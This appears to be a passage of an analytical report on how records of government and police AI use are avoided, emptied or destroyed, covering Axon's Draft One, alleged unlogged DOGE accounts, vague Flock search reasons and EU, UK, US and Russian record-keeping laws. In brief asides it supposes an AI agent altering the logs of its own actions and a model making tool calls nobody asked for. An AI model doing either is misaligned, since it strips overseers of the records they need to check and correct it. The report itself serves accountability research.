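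It is unclear what happened to Zero Trust after 2019, but the central government has since pushed hard for similar tools. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive*, a 2025 commentary by Stefanie Kam of RSIS, a research school in Singapore, describes how party inspectors in the city of Suihua used DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to find old-age subsidies going to three dead people. President Xi Jinping called for better anti-corruption tools in January 2025, and guidelines on using AI against rigged public tenders followed, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. That article also describes how investigators detained a manager of state assets in Zhejiang province after an AI system flagged several tenders. A court later sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, according to StratNews Global's *Xi Pushes AI to Root Out Bidding Corruption*.

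The Zhejiang case comes from state television, which had a strong incentive to pick a success, but it suggests that the leadership can overcome local reluctance when it cares enough. In both recent cases, AI searched the records of people far below that leadership, as one would expect if rulers log selectively.

### When the audit trail watches the staff

Some officials who resist logging have nothing to hide. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 100 professionals in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. The title refers to an organisation reshaping its work so that the work can be recorded for accountability purposes, often with unplanned side effects. The respondents came through an online recruitment platform, and many worked in commerce, professional services or finance, so the survey provides little evidence about police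 forces or repressive states.

Of the 100 respondents, 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who made mass changes to records to match performance targets, then reversed the changes after the audit. An auditor who saw only the current database would miss this, but a log of every edit would expose it. Some employees had more mundane reasons for avoiding a system, such as struggling with the technology. Of the 58 respondents who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the change positive.

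The survey also solidly supports the worry about surveillance. Forty-seven per cent of respondents said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance. Some described colleagues who had become depressed, less active or less focused, and one wrote of an "Orwellian feeling". Yet only 18 per cent saw the reuse of data as a concern for their own record-keeping.

In a repressive state, officials risk much more than a poor performance review. A police clerk might use the AI agent to check whether a journalist is on the watch list so that he can warn her, or an officer might quietly run fewer searches on protesters than his orders require. The log that would expose a commander selling phone locations would also expose both of them, so an official who avoids being logged may be acting out of decency.

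Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations restrict the use of accountability records for monitoring employees, and regularly check that the records' categories match the work people do. They also point to the principles of data protection law, under which organisations collect only the data their purpose requires, use it for nothing else and delete it when they no longer need it. Public employees in a democracy might be able to enforce such limits through a union or a court, but officials under a repressive ruler would have little reason to believe him if he announced the same limits.

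## How records of AI use are prevented, emptied or destroyed

An official who wants no record of his use of an AI system can use software that never creates one, get an account that the usual procedures do not cover, type something meaningless into the required fields, or have the entries deleted later. The cases below follow that order. They come from democracies, mainly the United States, and only the first involves a language model. None proves that a government was hiding repression. Some laws permit officials not to keep records, and a missing record does not by itself show anyone's motive.

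### A draft that vanished with the browser window

Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns and body cameras, sells police forces a program called Draft One. It transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft report. The model works only from what people said, so it leaves bracketed gaps for anything the officer saw. The officer fills the gaps, corrects mistakes, signs a statement that the report matches his memory, and submits it.

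In 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, investigated Axon's Draft One using police records and the company's manuals and marketing material. It found that the program kept neither the model's first draft nor any later version. When officers used another company's records system, the draft disappeared once they copied the text across and closed the window. After that, officers could only rely on memory to tell their own sentences from the model's.

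Axon was open with its customers about this. At a recorded discussion of the product, someone asked the manager responsible for it whether it would be possible to see later which parts the AI had suggested. He said Axon did not store the original draft, "and that's by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police forces and prosecutors.

Suppliers rarely come this close to explaining why a record does not exist. But the remark does not show that Axon wanted to protect dishonest officers, because prosecutors in the United States have to hand certain evidence to the defence, and an extra draft of every report means more work even when nobody has done anything wrong. EFF concludes that Axon seems to have designed the program to avoid audits. Axon acknowledges that the drafts are missing, but EFF is inferring the purpose.

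In a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon defended Draft One by arguing that it mirrors how police have always written reports, with only the final, approved version saved.

The comparison fails because an officer's own drafts all come from the same witness, whom a lawyer can question about any of them. With Draft One, the first version comes from an AI model, which cannot testify. Suppose a report states that a man "made a threatening gesture", a phrase EFF uses as an example. The officer may have seen the gesture and added it, or the model may have generated the phrase from the man's words. The signed report would be the same in either case.

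### Police forces that could not find their own AI reports

Outsiders exposed the gap by asking for records. In September 2024, Alfred Ng of Politico surveyed seven agencies and found that administrators could not identify which reports contained AI-generated language, according to EFF's guide to requesting such records. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, one of the customers Axon promoted most, told Ng they had no way to search for those reports. They gave EFF the same answer six months later.

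The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required officers to state at the bottom of a report that they had used Draft One, so it could identify these reports by searching for that statement. The search found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Forces without this requirement would have had to go through the activity logs officer by officer, or report by report.

In Frederick, Colorado, the police struggled with a request from Ng and asked Axon for help. A Frederick administrator who wrote to Axon about the request added, "We love having new toys until the public gets wind of them." An Axon representative first explained that the software had no filter for reports that involved AI, then wrote that the company tracked them internally and had exported the data. So Axon, not the police, had the record of which reports involved AI.

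Axon has since fixed part of this. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), an administrator can now run a report of all Draft One use across the organisation. The logs also show which recordings an officer used and what incident type he entered. This can expose an officer who changes the incident type to get a draft after finding that his force has blocked Draft One for, say, violent crime.

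### California's law and a setting that is off by default

California responded with SB 524, which became law in October 2025. A police force that uses AI to write a report must disclose this in the report and keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, according to CalMatters' *SB 524* (2025). It must also maintain an audit trail showing who ran the program and which audio or video went into the report, according to the law firm Aleshire & Wynder's *SB 524*.

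The law requires less record-keeping than the original bill would have. KVPR (2025), a Californian radio station, reported that the state's police chiefs' association and PORAC, a police union lobbying group, both opposed the bill. PORAC's president called the signed version an improvement because the original would have made short-staffed forces keep every AI-generated draft, including intermediate ones. He also objected to the liability that keeping them all would create.

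Draft One, in its existing form, could not comply with the law. When the bill became law, EFF saw three options for the police: get Axon to change the product, save the drafts on their own, or stop using Draft One. Axon announced a feature, due in December 2025, that would let a police force keep the original drafts and download them later.

Axon had presented the absence of drafts as a selling point, but it began to offer them within months of a law that required them. This suggests that the obstacle was never mainly technical. The feature is available only in the United States and is off by default because, Axon says, forces need time to update their policies first. Axon kept both limits in the guide's next edition, in May 2026. A force in a state without such a law can therefore continue as before by leaving the feature off.

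Even with the feature turned on, the record has gaps:

| Part of the record | Does Draft One keep it? |
|---|---|
| Officer's name and the recordings used | Yes |
| Incident type, charge level, whether there was an arrest | Yes |
| Whether the officer gave the model extra details | Yes |
| The extra details themselves | No |
| The model's first draft | Only if the police force turns this on |
| Edited versions before the final report | No |
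| The officer's signed acknowledgement | Yes |

The fourth row matters most for telling an officer's mistake from the model's. Before the model writes, an officer can type or dictate facts that the camera did not pick up, and Axon advises officers to treat this as an informal memo for their eyes only. If a first draft has a suspect reaching for his waistband, but nobody on the recording mentions it, either the officer supplied that detail or the model invented it. The log would show that the officer supplied something, but not what. A police force can also let officers produce a draft without a recording, and then the draft's only source is text that the system has thrown away.

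It is unclear whether this complies with SB 524. Dictated details might count as audio used to create the report, but typed ones would not. The missing text corresponds to the prompt in the earlier example of the detective and the police agent, and its absence leaves the same question unanswered.

A police force can still set the software to delete drafts along with the recordings they came from, though Axon warns against this where reports must be kept longer than recordings. If an official redacts part of a report under a partial sealing order, the software deletes the whole original draft. The new logs do record each deletion and each change to the retention settings, so an auditor could see that a draft had existed.

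### A false threat in Australia

Draft One made a serious mistake when police tested it on a past case, Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) also describes the test. The program's draft claimed that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who checked the body-camera footage, the woman had said there were "no threats or anything like that".

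The officer caught the error because he was testing the tool and compared the draft with the footage. In ordinary use, an officer in a hurry might have signed it. If he had corrected it and the system had not saved the first draft, nobody else would have learned that the model had turned a denial into an accusation. Without first drafts, outsiders can't see even the errors that officers catch, which are the best evidence of how often the model goes wrong.

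Sainsbury (2026), in *AI and the police. Axon's phantom officers and a vanishing audit trail*, puts Australian police spending on Axon's Tasers, cameras and cloud storage at $400 million and expects AI-written reports to come next. Unless Axon extends the retention feature beyond the United States, Australian forces would get the version without it, which California's law made unacceptable in that state.

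### What a judge does with a report of unknown authorship

Police in Gilbert, Arizona, arrested a woman after a domestic disturbance, and the officer disclosed that he had used Draft One for his report. Maricopa County court commissioner Daniel Fenzel found probable cause for the minor charges but gave the evidence limited weight because he had little information on how much the AI had contributed, according to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. He also rejected a more serious assault charge, but that was because the report did not show that the alleged victim had reason to fear injury.

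Fenzel released the suspect in a drink-driving case that involved Truleo, another company's AI tool. The report carried a note that it was based on the officer's own account, but the police had not included that account. Fenzel wrote that he could not tell whether a person or an AI had written the allegations.

These are early decisions by one commissioner, and other judges may be less strict, but they give police a practical reason to keep drafts. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026) reports that a lawyer for the Massachusetts chiefs' association told police chiefs at a 2026 conference to ask whether they could prove how a report came about. He also expected officers to check the drafts less carefully after dozens of good ones. A police force that kept its drafts could measure this by comparing how much officers edited them in their first and tenth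 months of using the tool. In a country where judges accept whatever the police submit, the police face no consequences in court for a missing draft.

### Accounts outside the usual procedure

Software can keep detailed logs of what ordinary staff do and no logs of what a few privileged users do. The most detailed recent allegation of this kind comes from the National Labor Relations Board, the US federal agency that handles disputes between employers and unions. It concerns access to data and did not involve an AI model. In early 2025, staff from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, were visiting federal agencies and asking for access to their systems.

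In a sworn declaration of April 2025, Daniel Berulis, who worked in the board's IT department, says an assistant chief information officer told him by phone on 3 March that staff had been instructed to skip the standard procedure when setting up DOGE's accounts and to make no logs or records of the accounts they created. His lawyers sent the declaration to the Senate's intelligence committee with Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025).

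Berulis heard this second-hand and does not name who gave the order. As he reports it, the order covered only records of the accounts' creation, not records of what the account holders did. But an investigator who does not know which accounts belonged to whom would struggle to use any later log of their activity.

DOGE was to receive "tenant owner" accounts at the board, which Berulis ranks above the chief information officer's access. The holder of such an account can read, copy and change the data, and can also hide logs, send them elsewhere or in some cases delete them. The board's administrators normally had to request high-level access each time, give a reason and wait for approval, and Berulis could get his highest role for at most an hour. The board already had an auditor role that did not allow changes, but Berulis says the suggestion that DOGE use it was not open to discussion.

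The agency's spokesman told the broadcaster NPR that DOGE had neither requested nor received access to the board's systems, and that an internal investigation had found no breach. If that is right, there were no exempt accounts. Although Berulis made his declaration under penalty of perjury and attached screenshots, it remains one side's account.

The arrangement he describes would be especially dangerous with an AI agent. An agent that works through a tenant-owner account can change the records of its own actions, whether or not anyone has told it to. Keeping no record of such an account would remove the easiest way to find out that an agent had used it.

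### "Investigation" as a reason for everything

A log can also cover every user and every search but record little about why anyone searched. Police must enter a reason when they search the Flock number-plate camera system described earlier, but a single word such as "investigation" is enough, as in the alleged stalking case in Milwaukee.

An empty purpose field matters less when an officer searches for the same person repeatedly. The software records the user, the time and the plate, so an auditor can see the repetition whatever reason the officer typed. Misuse against a whole group is harder to detect. If each plate appears only once, a search for an undocumented migrant's car looks the same as a search for a stolen one. Unless the officer recorded an honest reason, an auditor would need to know who owned each car and what the police wanted from them.

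Many officers did enter honest reasons for their searches. In May 2025, 404 Media reported on logs that the police in Danville, Illinois, had released to researchers. The logs contained more than 4,000 searches by state and local police across the country that appeared to be linked to immigration enforcement. Flock had no contract with the federal immigration agency at the time, but some local officers were evidently running searches for the agency.

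The same month, 404 Media reported that a sheriff's officer in Johnson County, Texas, had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman, giving the reason that she "had an abortion". Some of the cameras were in states where abortion is legal. The sheriff said that her family feared for her safety. Documents published later that year showed that his office had opened a death investigation of the fetus and had discussed with prosecutors whether they could charge the woman, which they could not. The log entry did not show whether the officers were trying to help or punish her, but without it nobody outside the sheriff's office would have known to question the search.

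Danville's log could expose officers elsewhere because a search of the national network adds an entry to the log of every police force whose cameras it covers. An officer in Texas could not remove the copy in Illinois, but he could have entered "investigation" as the purpose of his search, and the publicity gives the next officer a reason to do so. The purpose field is most informative when the officers filling it in see nothing wrong with the search or do not expect outsiders to read the entry.

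Flock has since introduced the AI auditing tool that flagged the officer in Shively, Kentucky. Such a tool can find unusual patterns without relying on the stated reason. It is better suited to finding an officer obsessed with one person than to finding a policy a whole department follows, because the policy is that department's normal pattern.

When a detective uses an AI agent, the prompt partly makes up for a vague purpose field, because he has to tell the agent what he wants for it to do the job. A system that stores the purpose field but discards the prompt loses the more accurate record of what he wanted.

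### Missing logs and an investigation called off

The last way to avoid a record is to destroy it after the system has created it. The deleted payments in Malawi are the clearest case so far. The declaration from the labour board describes gaps where Berulis expected to find logs, and these gaps are harder to interpret.

On about 5 March 2025, two days after the reported phone call, Berulis noticed that a large section of records about newly created network resources was missing. A monitoring tool that should have been collecting data was switched off. Colleagues had seen odd activity in NxGen, the board's case database, but none of them could retrieve the logs for that period. Berulis also found signs of an account with "Doge" in its name that no longer existed. Whistleblower Aid included his report of two other high-level accounts whose origin nobody in his team knew.

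Other systems had recorded traces of activity. Traffic data showed a spike of about 10 gigabytes leaving the network. The agency's cloud bill had risen by 8% in a month although the list of resources had not grown, which could mean that someone had created an expensive resource and quickly deleted it. The system had also blocked more than 20 attempts to log in from an address in Russia with what appeared to be the correct password for one of the new accounts.

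None of this established what had left the network or who had taken it. The spike in traffic showed how much data had left, but not which files. Berulis concedes that he cannot prove exactly which data was removed, because logs are missing and tools were disabled. He still considers an insider breach the reasonable conclusion, partly because only a handful of closely audited accounts in his department had enough access to do this, and their records did not match the activity.

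Some of the gaps may have come from weak logging, without anyone trying to hide anything. Berulis himself describes the board's defences against insiders as immature. It had several shared administrator accounts that nobody routinely checked, and when the network team tried to analyse the outgoing traffic, the necessary tools were missing or wrongly set up. Poor tools less easily explain why someone had switched off a monitor, or why security rules that had been in place for over a year were changed without any paperwork.

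An outside investigation might have shown which of these explanations was right. In late March the official in charge of security concluded that the board should report the matter to US-CERT, the federal team that responds to computer security incidents. Berulis says that in early April he and that official learned that instructions had come down to drop the report. He does not say who issued them. If his account is accurate, dropping the report may have done more harm than the missing logs, because outside experts could have looked for copies and traces that the board's own staff could not find. Some of this evidence does not last long, and one of the tools Berulis used went back only 30 days.

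### Who chose, who noticed and what survived

| Missing record | Who made the choice | Who noticed | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft One's first drafts | Axon, and now each police force | A journalist and EFF | Body-camera recordings; Axon's list of AI-assisted reports |
| Records of DOGE accounts (alleged, denied by the agency) | Unknown; a manager passed on the order | An IT employee | Bills, traffic data, blocked logins |
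| Reasons for Flock searches | The officer who searched | People he tracked, journalists, researchers | User, time and plate, with copies at other police forces |
| Malawi's deleted payments | Unknown | By one account, finance staff in a routine check | Bank records |

No head of government appears in the second column. That fits the argument that people well below the ruler often decide what an audit trail contains, although in two of the four cases it is unknown who gave the order or deleted the entries. Draft One shows that the supplier can also make that decision. Axon's choice of one default setting affected far more reports than any single police chief could have, and customers who preferred not to keep drafts got their preference without asking.

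Outsiders or junior staff usually noticed the gaps in the records. EFF could request police emails under public-records laws, people could search for their own number plates on a website, and Berulis could take his evidence to Congress, although someone taped a threatening note to his door while he was preparing it. In a state without such laws or a free press, the same gaps would probably stay unknown. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how common the practice is, and they probably make democracies look worse than repressive states.

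In each case, some evidence survived because another person or system had kept a record for its own purposes. Axon wanted to know who was using its product, and a bank has to keep track of cheques. But these records usually contain much less information than the one that went missing. Malawi's auditors could recover the amount and the payee because both are written on a cheque, whereas the labour board's cloud bill showed only that something had been running. If an AI agent misbehaved, a bill or a traffic graph might show when it was active, but not what it had read, what it had decided to do, or whether anyone had told it to.

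## Laws that let state AI use go unrecorded

An official who wants no record of his use of an AI system can often legally avoid keeping one. The law may not require a record, may exempt his agency, or may let him destroy the record once he finishes his work. The laws below come from the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and Russia, and only Russia is a repressive state. Some of them predate today's AI agents and cover databases or documents of every kind. The lawmakers and officials responsible usually gave reasons for the gaps, and some of those reasons were good.

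### The EU's AI Act and its exclusions

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires logging only for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used to judge the reliability of evidence, profile people during an investigation or assess migrants. The police agent in the earlier example would probably count as high-risk, because it compiles a driver's movements. A program that only turns a recording into a draft report might not.

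The EU AI Act's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must cover events that help people spot risks or substantial changes in the system and monitor how it works in use. These purposes concern the system's behaviour more than the official's, and for most systems the article does not require a record of who gave an order or why.

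It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage against a database. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. If police run a protester's photograph and find no match, the photograph need not be in the log. Article 26(10) partly makes up for this by requiring police to document each retrospective search in the relevant police file.

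Article 19 requires the supplier to keep the logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the operator, but each must keep only the logs under its control. They must keep them for at least six months unless another EU or national law provides otherwise. That is a short time in which to catch misuse. The Orange City officer's searches for his former girlfriend spanned seven months, so a police force that kept logs for only the minimum period could have lost the records of his first searches before he made his last.

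None of these duties apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption in Article 2(3) applies whoever uses the AI, so it also covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service. The Act's preamble justifies the exemption on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI.

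The exclusion depends on what a system is used for, whichever agency uses it. If an intelligence service's face-matching tool also helps the police with burglaries, the Act applies to it. But the government makes the first judgement about what counts as national security, usually in secret. If a minister called a group of journalists a security threat, the service could use the same tool on them without the logs that the Act would otherwise require. A court might later reject that label if it learned of the case. European Digital Rights, a network of civil-rights groups, opposed a blanket exclusion during the negotiations.

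Outsiders may also struggle to find out which systems exist. The Act sets up a mostly public EU database of high-risk systems, but Article 49(4) puts systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. These entries also leave out the description of the system's inputs and operating logic, and the summaries of the operator's impact assessments. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, had defended special treatment for police by citing the confidentiality of sensitive operational data. That is a fair reason to hide how a particular system works, but a weaker reason to hide that a police force has it.

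The logging duties have not started yet either. High-risk systems were due to comply from August 2026, or from August 2027 if they were part of regulated products such as machinery. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed both dates. The logging duties in *Article 12* of the EU AI Act now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the group that includes police and migration systems, and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. When the Commission proposed the delay, it argued that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

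Public authorities may have even longer for systems they already own. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave them until August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply, unless the design changed significantly before then.

### The older European rule on police databases

Article 25 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which the EU adopted in 2016, already requires logs whenever police or prosecutors collect, alter, consult, disclose, combine or erase personal data in an automated system, whether or not the system uses AI. Logs of consultation and disclosure must make it possible to establish the justification, date and time and, as far as possible, who consulted or disclosed the data and who received it.

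This would cover much of what the police agent did. Its searches of the plate readers and the phone-location portal were consultations of personal data, so the logs should record both. But the directive does not require logs of the prompt, the model version or the agent's reasoning. An overseer could learn that someone had consulted phone records through the organised-crime unit's credential, but not whether the detective had asked for them.

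The directive leaves the retention period to the member states. It also excludes national security, for the same treaty reason as the AI Act. It requires a justification, but its preamble suggests that an overseer may be able to work out the justification from the user's identity. A country could read this as permission not to ask officers for a reason.

Member states had to apply the directive from May 2018, but Article 63 allowed more time for older systems. If adding the logs would take disproportionate effort, states could give systems set up before 6 May 2016 until 6 May 2023. A state could extend this to 6 May 2026 for a particular system that would otherwise face serious operating difficulties, provided it told the Commission why. Some police databases could therefore lawfully lack these logs for ten years after the EU adopted the rule. Rebuilding old software was costly, but those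 old systems may also hold the most data.

### Britain stops asking why

The UK copied the directive's logging rule into its Data Protection Act 2018 and kept it after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then removed the requirement that police logs show the justification for consulting or disclosing someone's data. The logs must still show the date and time and, as far as possible, who consulted the data and who received it.

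The government argued that software can automatically record the time and the user but not the officer's reason, so officers had to type it in. It estimated that dropping this requirement would save 1.5 million hours of police time a year, worth about £42.8 million. It also argued that the recorded reason was of little use in an investigation, because an officer who misuses a database is unlikely to enter the real one.

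Opponents, including the Open Rights Group, a digital-rights organisation, replied that the change would make police less accountable and misuse harder to prove.

The plate-reader cases support both sides. The officer in the Milwaukee case allegedly gave an empty reason every time, which fits the government's argument, but honest reasons in Danville's logs exposed apparent immigration searches. A false reason can also be useful evidence. If an officer writes that a search was for a burglary case, an auditor can check the burglary file, but an officer who never had to give a reason can think of one after the auditor calls.

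The government's argument about the time officers spend typing is weaker for AI agents, because the prompt already comes close to a justification and the system could store it without taking any of the officer's time. But the 2025 Act, which removed the requirement to record a reason, doesn't require the police to keep the prompt instead. The Act was mainly meant to simplify the databases, but it may turn out to matter more for agents.

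### When a prompt becomes a US federal record

US federal agencies must preserve "federal records" and can destroy them only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. On 21 August 2026 the National Archives sent agencies guidance on how this law applies to AI. The guidance affects many people, since an official counted more than 3.4 million AI users across the government in May, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*.

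The law's definition has two parts. An agency must have made or received the information in the course of public business. It must also have preserved it, or the information must be "appropriate for preservation", as evidence of what the government did or because of what it contains. The National Archives concludes that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. To decide, an agency should consider whether it:

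- used the material in official business or relied on it in a decision;
- circulated it to others or integrated it into its own systems;
- controlled it, or has to keep it for legal or business reasons.

Whether a chatbot conversation is a record also depends on where it is stored. In the Archives' view, an agency has not necessarily "received" an answer that sits only on the servers of a service such as ChatGPT or Claude. Prompts are likely to be records if the agency has saved them in its own system and someone has circulated them or used them for more than personal convenience. If an official acts on a chatbot's advice but saves nothing, his reliance on the advice suggests that there is a record, while the lack of a saved copy suggests that there is none. The Archives gives each agency the main responsibility for deciding.

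The Archives does not tell agencies to leave the audit trail on when a product lets users switch it off. If an employee turns it on only to refresh her own memory, and nobody else uses it, the trail is likely to be a personal file. Keeping the trail inside the AI system does not make it a federal record, even if the agency logs everything its staff do on their work devices.

Two scenarios illustrate the difference. In one, an employee asks an AI platform some early questions for a white paper, with the audit trail on in case she needs it. She then changes the paper's focus and never uses, shares or saves the answers in an agency system. The material is probably not a record. In the other, an agency already keeps a trail of all its employees' AI use, and its security department suspects one employee of misusing resources. His entries become a federal record when the department copies them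 into an investigation file.

The second scenario protects the evidence only once somebody is suspicious. Before that, the trail may well be a non-record, which an agency can dispose of without a schedule from the Archives. The agency could delete the trail in March and have nothing to capture when a complaint arrives in April. Evidence that a model made a tool call nobody had asked for could be lost in the same way, since the call might be visible only in entries nobody had yet had reason to read. The Archives does not recommend deleting trails early, and reminds agencies that their policies must allow proper scrutiny by Congress and protect the rights of people the government affects.

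Agencies may not keep material for long even when it counts as a record. They need "transitory" records for less than 180 days and not for any financial or legal obligation, and can destroy them when they no longer need them. They use "intermediary" records to make later records, and can destroy them once the later records exist. If an official has a chatbot draft a letter refusing someone a benefit, the agency keeps the letter for as long as it keeps other such letters, but it could destroy the prompt and the first draft as soon as the letter is finished. The Archives considers the use of AI "secondary". Axon's Draft One originally handled police reports in much the same way, although federal records law does not cover local police.

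The guidance is stricter about some other AI materials. An agency that pays a contractor to write AI software must treat the code as a record, and it cannot destroy its AI policy documents or training datasets until a records schedule covers them. Unmodified commercial software, however, is not a record. The Archives expects agencies to keep documents on how a platform works in general, but does not ask them to record which model version answered a particular prompt.

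### Rough notes or evidence

The Archives is applying an old principle that officials may throw away rough notes nobody else has seen or relied on. According to National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?*, an appeals court reasoned similarly when it held that automatically generated browser histories were not agency records, because the agencies did not use them and employees largely controlled whether to delete them. That case was about the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public access to records, rather than the law on preserving them. National Law Review adds that chatbot conversations may be different, since an employee might deliberately ask for an analysis of a regulation and use the answer in official work.

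Critics object to the Archives' policy on which AI exchanges count as records. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies insulate their decisions from oversight if they create no records of their exchanges with AI. Marcum (2026) objected that there seemed to have been no chance to comment on the policy. Volokh (2026), in *Are the Government's Conversations with AI Accessible Under Public Records Laws*, presents a forthcoming article by the media lawyer Steve Zansberg, who holds that prompts and answers on public business should generally count as public or agency records. Zansberg concedes that no court has yet published a ruling on this and expects poor retention to be one of the practical barriers.

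The critics' best evidence is a case in which the prompts survived. In 2025, two DOGE staff members gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged one project because a book explored "a Black-led project". *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) recounts that DOGE used the answers to cancel more than 1,400 grants.

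In May 2026 a federal court found the cancellations unconstitutional, and the exchanges with ChatGPT helped show the discriminatory motive. The government claimed the exchanges had only provided context. The court answered that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. Ascher notes that such direct evidence is extremely rare in constitutional cases.

The Archives' guidance may not have preserved those prompts. DOGE relied on the answers to make decisions, which is a strong reason to treat the prompts as federal records. But an agency could also call them intermediary material and destroy them once it had its list of grants to cancel. This is an inference from the guidance, and no court has tested it. The guidance doesn't change an agency's separate duty to preserve evidence once it expects a lawsuit, which helps people who find out quickly that they have been wronged.

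At least some prompts are therefore poorly compared to rough notes, much as Draft One's drafts were poorly compared to an officer's own. In the grants case, the exchanges contained the stated reasons for the decisions, which the model had written and the staff had adopted in full. The argument for keeping everything isn't very strong either, because millions of trivial conversations would cost money to store and would contain a lot of personal data. A narrower rule could require agencies to keep the prompt and the answer whenever an official relies on them for a decision about a person, a grant or a regulation.

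Even preserved conversations may stay secret. Volokh's excerpt reports that DOGE and the Department of Housing and Urban Development refused FOIA requests for prompts they had used in making policy. WVIA's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania's open records office largely sided with the governor's office, which had argued that employees' ChatGPT logs were personal working papers or internal deliberations. These disputes are about public access, so a court or an auditor might still see the conversations if the agency has kept them.

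### The president's chatbot and the national security systems

The Presidential Records Act of 1978 covers the president and his staff. In April 2026 the Justice Department declared it unconstitutional (Axios, *Inside Trump's assault on public records*, 2026). A court ordered the White House to comply anyway. The department has asked an appeals court to overturn that order, arguing that the Act intrudes on executive power by making the White House preserve such a wide range of documents (Foretek, *DOJ Says Records Act Chills 'Candid' White House Advice*, 2026).

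This fight began over records in general but now extends to AI. TIME reported that in December 2025 President Trump had asked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, how Venezuelans might respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. US forces seized Maduro weeks later. In October 2026 two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, demanded that the White House preserve such conversations, which they consider presidential records. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records* reports that they also asked what controls the White House has for logging and auditing its employees' use of chatbots.

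*Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that a White House official told Politico the administration preserves all records the law requires. That statement gives little assurance while the administration's lawyers argue that the main law on the subject is invalid. There is no evidence that Grok's answer determined the operation in Venezuela or that anyone has deleted the conversation, but a leader who logs selectively would leave out this kind of record.

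Military and intelligence systems are exempt from another set of US rules, Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It requires agencies to document the purpose, data quality and potential impacts of "high-impact" AI. Agencies must safely stop using AI that falls short of the requirements, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*. This documentation describes a system as a whole and does not record what an official asked it on a given day.

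The memorandum does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. US law defines these as systems used for intelligence work, military command or weapons, among other purposes, but not for routine administration such as payroll. The exemption follows an older division of responsibility, in which the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies oversee the security of their own systems. They must still follow federal records law. An army office that relies on an AI answer in a decision must therefore apply the same test as any other agency, though few outsiders could tell whether it had done so if the system is classified.

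### Russia's exemption for police and security bodies

Russia's biometric data law of December 2022, Federal Law No. 572-FZ, governs a state system that stores face and voice data so that banks and other organisations can identify people. The law limits who may use such data and generally requires the person's consent. Police and security bodies are exempt when acting for purposes such as defence, state security and public order. Russia's general law on personal data also lets them process biometric data for such purposes without consent.

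The 2022 law mainly covers identification and data storage, so ending the exemption would not by itself create an audit trail of police searches. More importantly, no other law seems to require one. The European Court of Human Rights noted in 2023 that Russian law did not oblige police to record their use of facial recognition. Police who search Moscow metro cameras for a protester's face therefore have fewer legal duties than a bank that checks a customer's face.

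The EU also exempts national security, but its member states must still log ordinary police searches of personal data. Russia's exemption includes public order, which covers most of what police do at a demonstration. A Russian official can therefore leave a search of a protester's data unrecorded without claiming that the protester threatens the state.

### The rules compared

| Instrument | What must be recorded | For how long | Who or what is exempt |
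|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Events in high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | Exclusively military, defence or national security uses |
| EU Law Enforcement Directive | Six kinds of operation on personal data; justification for consultation and disclosure | No period set | National security; some pre-2016 systems until May 2026 |
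| UK Data Protection Act 2018, as amended in 2025 | The same operations, without the justification | No period set | Intelligence services, which have separate rules |
| US Federal Records Act, as the National Archives applies it to AI | Material an agency used, relied on or shared, depending on the circumstances | Depends on the type; intermediary records only until the next record exists | Personal files and other non-records; the president, under a separate Act |
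| US budget office memorandum M-25-21 | Impact assessments of high-impact AI | No period for logs | National security systems |
| Russian Federal Law No. 572-FZ | No log of police searches | None | Police and security bodies acting for defence, security or public order |

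## Telling deliberate avoidance from neglect and lawful secrecy

An auditor who asks a police force for an AI agent's log and gets nothing learns little about why it is missing. The force may have deleted it to protect a commander, lacked the money to store it, or deleted it after six months as the law allowed.

A missing log is weak evidence that an operator is avoiding records on purpose. Suppose, for illustration, that one operator in five does so, and that 90% of those have no usable log. If 60% of the other operators have none either, because they are poor or badly organised, a missing log raises the chance of deliberate avoidance only from 20% to about 27%.

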